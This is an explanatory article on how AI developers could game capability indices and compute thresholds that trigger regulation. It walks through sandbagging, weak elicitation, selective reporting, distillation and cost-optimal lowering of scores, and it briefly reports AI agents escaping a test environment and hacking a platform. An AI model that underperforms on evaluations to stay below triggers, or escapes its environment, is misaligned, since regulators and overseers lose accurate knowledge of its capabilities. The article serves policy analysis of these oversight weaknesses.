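# Gaming of AI warning indices that trigger regulation

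## What is an AI warning index, and why would a developer want to move it?

An AI warning index is a single number that combines several measurements of an AI system to signal when the system has become dangerously capable. Most of the measurements are scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for marking the answers. An index appeals to governments because officials can't study fifty test reports every time a company releases a model, and a law needs a threshold. But once the threshold exists, a company that would rather stay below it has a reason to care about the number itself, apart from the capabilities it is meant to measure.

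The number is a composite index, and the measurements that go into it are its components. A component need not be a benchmark. It could be pretraining loss, for instance, which is a model's error in predicting unseen text after its first stage of training. The simplest way to combine components is a weighted sum:

I = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

Here the x's are component scores and the w's are weights. Each weight is how much the index moves when its component moves by one point. Suppose x₁ is a programming test, x₂ a mathematics test and x₃ a test of knowledge useful for making biological weapons, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A model that scores 80, 70 and 55 has an index of 40 + 21 + 11 = 72.

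A trigger is the value of a measure at which a legal duty, a restriction or a commitment takes effect. If the trigger is 70, this model is two points over. It would drop below the trigger if its programming score fell by a little more than 4 points, its mathematics score by about 7, or its biology score by a little more than 10. A lower biology score is accurate if the model has become worse at biology. Gaming means changing a measured score without the matching change in what the score stands for, such as lowering the biology score of a model that is still as good at biology as before.

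### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The leading real index of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI publishes. The AI company Anthropic computes an internal version of it, the AECI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which borrows from the statistics of school examinations. It predicts the score of model m on benchmark b as

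score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is the benchmark's slope. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope fixes how fast scores climb around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that share a difficulty of 145.4: WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should get 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI; at 150 the figures are 59% and 72%. Climbing from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and only 13 on ARC-AGI.

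A program estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes by searching for the values that best reproduce the recorded scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the possible pairings of model and benchmark had no score. The fit can still compare two models that never took the same test, provided that other models link the tests they did take. The index has since grown, and Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Epoch runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes 32 from outside leaderboards, and relies on developers' own reports for the remaining 14, most of which are old.

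The same fit produces the weights, and nobody chooses them directly. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the index as giving more weight to benchmarks that "carry the most signal", with difficulty inferred from the data. The 2025 paper used least squares, which picks the values that make the squared errors smallest. If the difficulties and slopes are held fixed, a small change in one score moves the model's estimated capability roughly in proportion to α_b·p(1 − p), where p is the score that the formula predicts. The weights therefore differ from model to model and shift as models improve. For a model at 145.4, ARC-AGI has about 2.6 times the effect of WeirdML. For a model at 165, which has a predicted score of 98% on ARC-AGI, WeirdML has more than three times the effect of ARC-AGI.

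Epoch has since replaced least squares with a Bayesian fit, which gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty, according to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026). The new fit also changes the arithmetic above. It estimates how noisy each benchmark is and assumes less scatter near 0% and 100%, so a lost point on a test where scores are already near 100% counts for relatively more than before. People still make some important decisions, above all which benchmarks to include.

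Epoch's scale is arbitrary, fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. In the same data, Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scored 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, which is as wide as five or six months of progress at the frontier. If a law had set its trigger at 160, it would have been unclear whether this model had reached it, even if everyone involved had acted honestly.

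Ho and colleagues say that one number can't represent everything a model can do, and that they assumed it could for simplicity. Epoch AI found some support for this assumption in 17 benchmarks, where the median rank correlation between pairs was 0.73, and still 0.68 for benchmarks from different subject areas. A divergence alarm, which sounds when indicators that normally move together move apart, would depend on this regularity. But Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. A warning index could therefore miss a model that a regulator would want to know about, one that is dangerous in one field and mediocre elsewhere.

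Epoch built the ECI to compare models and track progress. It measures general capability, so it reflects danger only to the extent that the two are correlated. Ho and colleagues suggest that the index might also give early notice if AI systems began to speed up AI research, which is a different kind of warning from a trigger on a single model. In tests on simulated data, they could reliably detect a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months.

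### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The worry about such numbers is older than AI. In 1970, the Bank of England published work by Charles Goodhart, one of its economists, showing a stable statistical relation between the amount of money in the economy and incomes and interest rates. The Bank used the finding as one argument for lifting its direct limits on bank lending, but within a couple of years the relation had broken down. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, attributes much of the breakdown to the change of rules. Banks that were newly free to compete offered such high rates on deposits that some customers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it again, which swelled the measured money supply. Similar relations failed in most developed countries in those years, and the worst failure was almost always in the central bank's preferred indicator. In Britain, the relation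 remained stable for a narrower measure of money that the Bank had not made its main one.

Goodhart turned this into what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference in Australia. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, give the original wording: a regularity that statisticians have observed "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version, which *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) repeats, is blunter: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The original describes only a tendency, so some measures may hold up better than others. For an index, the useful version of the law is that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once rewards or punishments depend on it.

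Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more a society bases decisions on a quantitative indicator, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more the indicator will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor", as Manheim and Garrabrant quote it. The second effect, which is easy to overlook, can arise in AI evaluations because they depend on elicitation, the effort that testers make to bring out the best a model can do. A company that used to search hard for dangerous abilities, because it wanted to know about them, may search less hard once finding one would delay a release. The index would then become less accurate, and the company would know less about its own model.

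Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways a measure can diverge from its goal, only some of which require anyone to misbehave.

In the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, nobody manipulates the measure. Any imperfect measure equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting high scores also selects lucky ones. Epoch, for example, takes a model's highest score on each benchmark across different settings, so a model tested in ten settings has had ten chances at a lucky run. The size of the problem depends on the noise. With normally distributed noise, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* finds only a weak effect, in which the measure becomes less informative at the top. If extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, a higher score goes with a lower true value among the highest scorers.

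The extremal variant arises when a measure moves outside the range in which people checked it. When Epoch launched the ECI, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of software tasks that models could complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. The best models then scored around 150, so a regulator who used that relation to interpret a score of 174 would be extrapolating across nearly five doublings.

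In the causal variant, the regulator's intervention breaks the link between the index and what it is meant to measure. Suppose a government agency gives every developer the same improved software for running the component tests, to make results comparable. Scores rise for every developer even though no model has changed, so a trigger that the agency chose using the old scores now applies to models it was never meant to cover.

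The adversarial variant needs someone whose aims differ from the regulator's. An example is a developer whose model scores 72 when the trigger is 70, and who finds a way to lower the score by two points. A trigger creates this variant, while the other three can make an index unreliable even if it has no legal consequences. Manheim and Garrabrant call the version that works through incentives a cobra effect, after the (possibly invented) story of a colonial bounty on dead cobras in India that led people to breed them. In their model, the regulator ties the agent's interests to the measure, and the agent responds by changing some other cause of the measure that the regulator had not observed or had assumed was constant. Elicitation effort fits that description well. While developers want high scores, they can be relied on to test their models at full strength, so a regulator studying past results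 would see their effort as constant. Once there is a trigger, developers have a reason to reduce that effort to lower the score.

### Two directions of pressure

Most complaints about benchmarks concern upward gaming, which means raising a score to win customers or prestige. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review from the European Commission's research centre, describes benchmarks as central to the release and marketing of new models. It cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI. Even very small differences can make news. ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place on the ECI by beating GPT-5.5 Pro 161 to 160, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

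Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may report only their best results, so it also uses its own test runs and leaderboards that publish scores regardless of the result. These results are close to independent indicators, which are measurements that a developer does not run and cannot easily influence. Preventing influence is harder than having someone else run the test, because a developer can train a model on any questions that are public. The usual defence is a held-out test, whose questions stay hidden from developers. Epoch accepts that its index will overestimate models whose makers have optimised for particular benchmarks.

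A trigger rewards downward gaming, which means lowering a score to avoid the consequences of a high one. Deliberately scoring below true ability is called sandbagging, whether the developer or the model chooses to do it. Hiding test questions does little to prevent it, because nobody needs to see a question in advance to answer it badly. Evidence of gaming in one direction is also weaker evidence of gaming in the other than it might seem. A company caught inflating its scores has shown that it responds to incentives and has some technical means, but its incentive came from customers, who don't pay for low scores.

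This is also why some components are much harder to lower than others. For example, if every launch announcement includes a certain programming benchmark, a developer that reports a poor score on it looks worse than its competitors. The developer also can't easily report the low score only to the regulator, because outsiders can run the same benchmark on the released model. For their results to match the low score, the developer would have to sell a worse product.

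Hardly any customer chooses a model for its ability to help someone grow a pathogen, so a low score on a test of that ability loses few sales and may even be good publicity. If the developer runs the test itself and outsiders can't repeat it, the score can drop because the testers stopped early, which also saves money. A low score on hacking tests hurts sales more, because security firms pay for models that can find weaknesses in software, and Epoch includes hacking benchmarks in its index and publishes a separate cyber version.

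In the example with the trigger at 70, the weights alone are a poor guide to what a developer would do. Programming has the largest weight, so a drop of just over 4 points in that score would be enough to avoid the trigger. The biology test has the smallest weight, so its score would have to fall by more than 10 points. A developer that wants to keep its customers would probably still choose to lower the biology score, which is the only one of the three components that measures the danger directly.

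## Which laws and company rules already depend on a measured level of AI capability?

No binding rule in force in December 2026 is triggered when a composite index reaches a set value. Most laws on advanced models use a much cruder measure, the amount of computation used in training, and most company rules use descriptions of dangerous things a model might be able to do. So nobody has a legal reason to game an index like the ECI yet. That could change quickly, because a draft bill in the US Congress would let a government agency require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

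Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens needs about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European Union's threshold and below California's.

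| Rule and status | Measure | Who measures | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 (in force) | Training compute | Developer | 10²⁵ operations | Presumed systemic risk, with duties to test the model and report serious incidents |
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII (in force) | Seven criteria, including benchmarks and number of users | European Commission | No fixed value | Same duties |
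| California, SB 53 (in force) | Training compute and company revenue | Developer | 10²⁶ operations; $500 million a year for the heavier duties | Safety framework, reports on new models, incident reports |
| New York, RAISE Act (takes effect January 2027) | Training compute and company revenue | Developer | 10²⁶ operations; $500 million a year | Safety framework, incident reports |
| US executive order, June 2026 (voluntary) | Not public | US government | Not public | Government access up to 30 days before release |
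| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Evaluations | Independent organisations | No binding federal standard | Government could block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Evaluations | Independent organisations | Regulator's approval | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Evaluations; no named measure for the pace of growth | Government evaluators inside companies | Standards still to be written | Government could block release and require limits on growth |
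| Company safety frameworks (self-imposed) | Ability to do specified dangerous things | Mostly the developer | Usually a description in words | Stronger safeguards |

### The European Union

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". One of the two ways a model can enter this class is by having capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have such capabilities. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model is an exception.

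On the second route, the Commission itself designates a model, using the criteria in Annex XIII. These are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, training compute, the kinds of input and output, results on benchmarks and other evaluations, reach in the EU market, and the number of registered users. This is the closest binding law comes to a composite index, but the list has no weights and no trigger, so a developer that lowered one benchmark score couldn't work out how much it had gained.

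Article 51 also lets the Commission amend the threshold and add benchmarks and indicators as technology changes, and gives improvements in algorithms as an example. The Commission could arguably introduce an index this way without a new law. Its July 2025 guidelines kept the threshold at 10²⁵ and covered how to count computation towards it. The EU's voluntary code of practice, finalised the same month, relies more on measured capability. Developers that follow it must define measurable tiers of risk by what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

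### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. A developer with revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that includes its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and it can face a civil penalty for breaking that framework. This gives company thresholds some legal force. If a company wrote an index value into its framework, that value would also have legal force, even though no legislature had chosen it.

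SB 53 also has a trigger for incidents, but an early one did not set it off. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Several of the law's incident categories require a death or an injury. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked the state to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the state's next steps on mandatory safety standards.

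New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, resembles California's law. Illinois has since become the third state with a frontier law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These requirements are fairly light, and a company that faces only paperwork above a threshold has less reason to stay below it than one whose release would be blocked.

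### Federal rules and proposals

The June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the US government gets access to top models up to 30 days before release. An October analysis on the legal website Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that the result is licensing in practice, noting that in June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for over two weeks. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the government considers measured scores when choosing which models to examine.

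The three proposals in Congress, none of them law, would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and give the government power to block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. An earlier draft by Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). All three current proposals would leave stronger state laws in place, so a developer could face several triggers at once, each with its own measure.

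The SAFE AI Act would create the most demand for an index. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), lists civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models among the act's provisions. The draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, require developers to specify limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs used to build them, and to stay within those limits. The clause, as Hashim and colleagues quote it, names no measure, and on its face it leaves companies to specify the limits. Most of the act would not take effect for 18 months, which leaves time to choose a measure.

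Limits on inputs could use training compute, but limits on capabilities would need another measure. Pretraining loss is one candidate. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied with Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). A composite index is another candidate, but the ECI would be too imprecise for a tight limit because the uncertainty in a single model's score can be as large as the growth a law might allow in half a year.

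A law can also set its threshold by threatened harm rather than measured capability. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). No benchmark score would automatically meet that threshold, but someone would still have to estimate the harm, and much of the evidence would presumably come from capability tests.

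### Company safety frameworks

Companies wrote capability thresholds before legislatures did. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risk without enough safeguards, such as helping people with a basic technical background to build and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers can test for this by asking novices to simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without it, and comparing their success rates. OpenAI's April 2025 framework has two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too.

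These thresholds are written in words, so somebody has to decide which test results count as crossing them. This used to be easy, because models failed tests that any dangerous model would have passed, but it has become harder. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) describes how developers built newer and harder evaluations to show that their models remained below the thresholds, and how by early 2026 models had nearly exhausted even METR's set of long software tasks. Once a model passes every test, a company can only claim that it is below the threshold by arguing that the tests are too easy or by finding other evidence, and the company can do either without lowering any score.

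At least one company has softened the consequences of crossing a capability threshold. Anthropic's 2023 policy included commitments to pause, but its February 2026 rewrite replaced them with safety roadmaps and risk reports, according to *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026). This change makes gaming less tempting, but it also makes the threshold less useful.

### The Capability Surge Index

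Mehta makes the fullest proposal for an index that would guide regulation. He models it on Basel III, the international rules on bank capital, which let regulators make banks hold more capital when lending grows unusually fast compared with the economy. Mehta wants AI companies to face stricter controls, such as more audits, slower deployment or isolation from networks, when capabilities advance unusually fast across the industry. A Capability Surge Index with three inputs would signal when this happens.

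The slowest input is the recent rate of change in a quantity called effective compute-at-risk, added up across the most important companies. For a single model it is

ECAR = C × A × R

where C is effective training compute, A is autonomy and R is reach, meaning the share of users and other systems that the model could affect. A and R run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed systems so far. A model with C = 10²⁶, A = 0.8 and R = 0.5 has an ECAR of 4 × 10²⁵. The two faster inputs are the number of models crossing dangerous-capability thresholds declared in advance, and the slope of scores on standard tests of AI agents. Mehta gives no weights for combining the three.

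The first input, autonomy (A), is measured relative to the leading system, so a model's ECAR falls by half if a competitor releases a system twice as autonomous as the current leader, even though the model itself hasn't changed. If every company doubles the autonomy of its systems at the same time, no value of A changes. The index should detect that kind of surge, but it could do so only through the other two inputs.

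Under what Mehta calls "guided discretion", the regulator would have to respond to the index in public and give reasons, but it would still make the final decision on the controls, so the index is not a trigger in the strict sense. A company would also have trouble moving the index alone. If five companies contributed equally to the ECAR total, one that cut its own ECAR by 10% would lower the total by 2%, and its competitors would get most of the benefit. A single model that crosses a declared danger threshold can bring stricter controls immediately, so that threshold is a real trigger, and I expect it to be the more attractive target for gaming. Mehta treats gaming of the underlying metrics as the most important structural weakness of the scheme.

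Mehta proposes a voluntary pilot in which two parts of the Commerce Department would collect reports on AI incidents and do the technical evaluation. Neither has the legal power to demand these reports.

### Training compute as a trigger

Training compute has the longest record of any of these measures. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Compute is attractive to regulators because, as Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy team point out, companies decide roughly how much to use before training starts, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and it is comparable between companies. When the EU drafted its law, pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute, and more pretraining compute reliably produced a more capable model.

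Distillation is the clearest way around a compute threshold. A small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher", which takes far less computation than learning the same things from raw text. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. Suppose a company uses 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train a teacher, 10²⁵ to generate the teacher's outputs, and 4 × 10²⁵ to train a student on them. Producing the student's abilities took 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations in total, but Epoch AI says current policies typically count only the student's own training run, which is well below 10²⁶.

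The teacher is still over the threshold, so California's law would still apply to this company, but it could release the student without the report that the law requires for a new frontier model. A company that distils somebody else's teacher might have no model over the threshold. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this problem by covering models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute.

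A developer might also try to stay below a compute threshold by splitting up its training. Dividing one model's training into stages wouldn't help in California, because the law adds the stages together. Training separate models might work better. A company could train three specialised models with 6 × 10²⁵ operations each, all below the 10²⁶ threshold, and sell them as one product that sends each request to the right model. Together they would have used 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations. Whether a regulator could treat the three as one model would depend on the legal definition of a model, and any threshold that applies to individual models has this weakness. There is no public evidence that a developer has split its training for this reason.

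The rules also differ in whether they count computation used to generate synthetic training data. The EU includes it, and Biden's order did not. For Microsoft's phi-4, which Epoch AI calls a fairly extreme case, generating this data took about a quarter of the pretraining compute. A model with the same proportions and a total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations would exceed the EU's threshold but count as 0.9 × 10²⁵ under the American rule. Neither rule counts the reward models that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Tools such as web search can make a finished model much more capable without adding any training compute.

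Companies can have legitimate reasons for these practices. Meta distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one, and companies usually do this because small models are cheaper to run. Lowering training compute saves a company money, whereas lowering its programming benchmark score loses it customers. If a model came in just below the compute threshold, a regulator would find it very hard to tell evasion from good engineering.

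Training compute has since failed as a measure of capability, with no sign of evasion. In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had used under 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. That figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Another commenter there noted that the very largest Claude models may still have used more. Days before Kaplan's disclosure, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had associated leading models with roughly 10²⁷ operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. On Kaplan's figures, some of the most capable models of 2026 were below California's threshold for a frontier model.

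Better methods get more capability out of each operation. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on top of it. Additional training that likely used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, along with more time to reason, raised the score on a set of hard science questions from 48% to 77%. Across the field, Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two to keep covering equally capable models. Sacks was already objecting that a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ would impose costs on smaller developers.

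## How can a developer move a composite index without changing what it stands for?

The main argument for measuring capability directly is that compute thresholds go out of date as training methods improve. But a developer has far more ways to influence a capability score than to influence a count of training operations. It decides how to train the model, which version to test, how hard the testers try, which results to publish and when to release. It can also lobby over how the index works. Most of these choices are legal, and honest developers have to make nearly all of them too.

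In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) use the legal term "avoision" for conduct that follows the letter of a law while defeating its purpose, and they list forms it could take under the EU AI Act. Companies have a reason to prefer avoision to plain lawbreaking, since complying with the act may cost up to €400,000 for some AI systems, by estimates they cite, and its heaviest fines reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue. Yew and colleagues found little documentation of avoision under the act so far and argue mostly from precedents in other fields.

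### The available routes

A developer can raise the index by training its model on material that resembles the most heavily weighted tests. In the earlier example, with weights of 0.5 for programming, 0.3 for mathematics and 0.2 for biology, a point gained in programming raises the index as much as two and a half points in biology. Some of the gain from practice will be real skill, and the rest will be familiarity with the format. To lower the index, the developer can train the model to score lower on one of the components. If the training really removes the ability, the lower score is accurate and the regulator's aim is met. If the model only stops showing the ability on the test, and a user could recover it with little effort, the developer has gamed the index.

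Weak elicitation requires no change to the model. Ho and colleagues point out that benchmark scores depend heavily on the prompt, the amount of computation the model may use while answering, and the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps. A developer can leave all of these at mediocre settings. An inspector who later finds a poor prompt can't easily tell whether the testers were gaming the index or short of time.

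Companies also usually have several versions of a model to test, including copies saved at different points in training and settings that allow more or less reasoning. Epoch AI counts only the highest score, so one strong run is enough to raise a result, but the result stays low only if every recorded run is weak. This asymmetry is useful in a warning index, as long as somebody besides the developer can run the tests. But Epoch only combines results for models with the same name and release date. A company that sold its long-reasoning setting under another name would get two index values, and a trigger might apply to only one of them.

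A developer can also report scores selectively. Yew and colleagues use the term "benchmark shopping" for choosing tests on which a model doesn't look powerful enough to fall into the AI Act's systemic-risk class. How well this works depends on how the index treats missing scores. The example model, with scores of 80, 70 and 55, has an index of 72 against a trigger of 70. Suppose the regulator rescales the remaining weights when a score is missing. If the developer withholds the programming score, the index falls to (21 + 11)/0.5 = 64. If it withholds the biology score, the index rises to about 76. To stay below the trigger, the developer would therefore hide its best result, whether or not that result indicated danger. A regulator could prevent this by counting a missing score as 100.

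A developer might even avoid having an index value. Epoch AI includes a model in the ECI only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. A very strong model with published results only on old, easy tests could score above 90% on all of them and have no ECI value.

The timing of releases would matter most under a limit on how fast an index may rise. Suppose a law let the ECI of a company's best released model rise by 7 points every six months, which is the recent pace at the frontier according to Epoch AI. A company whose new model was 14 points better than its last could release a weakened version now and the full version six months later. It would publicly appear to comply throughout, although it had the full capability from the start. Timing could also matter for an ordinary trigger, because Epoch fits all models together, so new results for some models may slightly shift the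 values of others. A developer close to the threshold might hurry or delay a release, depending on which way it expected its own value to move.

The company in this example could also keep the full version internal indefinitely. An index that relies on outside testing can't include a model that no outsider has used. The EU AI Act exempts models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Yew and colleagues note that this exemption doesn't clearly exclude commercial research, and they expect some companies to label work as research knowing that the results may leak into products. An internal model could, for example, write code or generate training data for the models on sale, much as distillation passes on the abilities of a model above a compute threshold.

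### Lobbying over the components

Yew and colleagues leave lobbying out of their taxonomy, but it may take the least effort, since one successful argument can affect every later model. Suppose the developer in the example persuades the regulator to lower the weight on programming from 0.5 to 0.3 and raise the weight on biology from 0.2 to 0.4. The index becomes 24 + 21 + 22 = 67, which is below the trigger, although no score has changed. The request would sound like a call for a stricter rule, because it asks for more attention to biological weapons. To prevent this, the regulator would have to choose a new trigger whenever it changed the weights.

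The choice of benchmarks also matters. Ho and colleagues refitted their index 100 times, each time dropping a random selection of benchmarks. Their main estimate of frontier progress was 0.55 units a year on the paper's original scale, and the refits gave a 95% interval of 0.43 to 0.64. Under a limit on growth, the same industry could therefore appear to progress about one and a half times as fast with one set of benchmarks as with another. Someone who chose benchmarks for their effect on the result could presumably widen that range.

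Technical corrections can have large effects too. Epoch found errors in 43% of the questions in the first three tiers of an older version of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, so it rescales scores on those tiers so that a raw score of 57% counts as 100% and a raw score of 40% counts as 70%. A developer could sincerely argue that questions are faulty, and the resulting correction could still determine whether its model crosses a regulatory trigger.

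Developers wouldn't all lobby for the same changes. If Anthropic and Google both wanted lower index values, Anthropic would gain from more image tests, where its models are relatively weak, and Google from fewer. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that whoever controls benchmarks can shape how the public understands AI progress. They also expect private producers to invest too little in good tests, because most of the benefit goes to other people. That would leave an opening for large developers, which can fund new benchmarks and have an interest in which ones exist.

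### Which components a developer would move

With several components to choose from, a developer would put its effort where it moves the index most cheaply. Let mᵢ be the number of points by which the developer lowers component i, and suppose that this costs cᵢmᵢ²/2. The cost covers lost sales, staff time and the risk of getting caught. Squaring mᵢ makes the first point cheap and each further point more expensive. This seems realistic, because nobody would remark on a programming score that was one point low, but a fall of 20 points would need an explanation. To lower the index by 5 points, the developer has to

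minimise c₁m₁²/2 + c₂m₂²/2 + c₃m₃²/2, subject to w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + w₃m₃ = 5.

Taking one more point off component i costs about cᵢmᵢ and lowers the index by wᵢ, so the cost per index point is about cᵢmᵢ/wᵢ. If this cost differed between two components, the developer could save money by lowering the cheaper component more and the other less. The total cost is therefore lowest when the cost per index point is the same for every component, which makes mᵢ proportional to wᵢ/cᵢ.

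With the same weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 but costs of 1, 1 and 4, biology is four times as hard to move as the others, perhaps because an outside laboratory runs the test. The ratios wᵢ/cᵢ are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.05. Multiplying them by 14.3 gives falls of 7.1, 4.3 and 0.7 points, which together lower the index by 5 points at a cost of 35.7. Getting the same reduction from programming alone would take a fall of 10 points and cost 50, while getting it from biology alone would take a fall of 25 points and cost 1,250.

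| Cost factors (programming, mathematics, biology) | Cheapest falls, in points | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 6.6, 3.9, 2.6 | 32.9 |
| 1, 1, 4 | 7.1, 4.3, 0.7 | 35.7 |
| 4, 1, 1 | 3.2, 7.8, 5.2 | 64.9 |
| 4, 4, 1 | 5, 3, 8 | 100 |

The developer puts more effort into tests that have a high weight and are easy to manipulate. Making the biology test four times as hard to move adds less than a tenth to the total effort, because the developer was mostly using the other two tests. Doing the same for programming, which has the largest weight, nearly doubles the total. The last row is closer to the commercial pressures described earlier. Gaming takes the most effort in that case, but the largest fall is in biology, despite its small weight.

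The total cost of gaming the score rises with the square of the distance to the trigger. With costs of 1, 1 and 4, a developer that would save 35.7 by staying below the trigger would game the score of any model up to 5 points above it. If the saving were four times as large, this range would double to 10 points. A regulator might then see a cluster of models just below the trigger and a gap just above it.

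Real costs won't follow this curve exactly. If each point within a component cost the same, the developer would lower the index entirely through the component with the highest ratio of weight to cost. Weak elicitation also requires less testing, so its first few points may save money, which would make the temptation greater than these figures suggest.

Indices with published weights already exist. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes several, each for a single field such as law or healthcare. The weights reflect how often a capability appears in that field's real work. Artificial Analysis runs every component test itself, so a developer can't withhold a bad result or report a flattering one, but the developer can still look up how much a point on each test adds to the index.

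### How much one score moves the ECI

The ECI's weights come out of the fit, so a developer would have to calculate them. For the least-squares version in the 2025 paper this is fairly easy if three things hold: the benchmark difficulties and slopes stay fixed, the predicted scores are close to the real ones, and the fit has no regularisation, which is a small penalty on extreme estimates. The starting point is the quantity from earlier that sets a score's influence, with p_b for the predicted score on benchmark b:

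g_b = α_b·p_b(1 − p_b)

The best estimate of the model's capability C is the one at which the prediction errors, each multiplied by its g_b, add up to zero. If the score s_b changes slightly, C has to move to restore the balance, and it moves by

dC/ds_b = g_b / Σg²

where the sum runs over all the benchmarks the model took. For three benchmarks with slopes of 2, the values are:

| Score on the benchmark | g_b | dC/ds_b |
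|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.38 |
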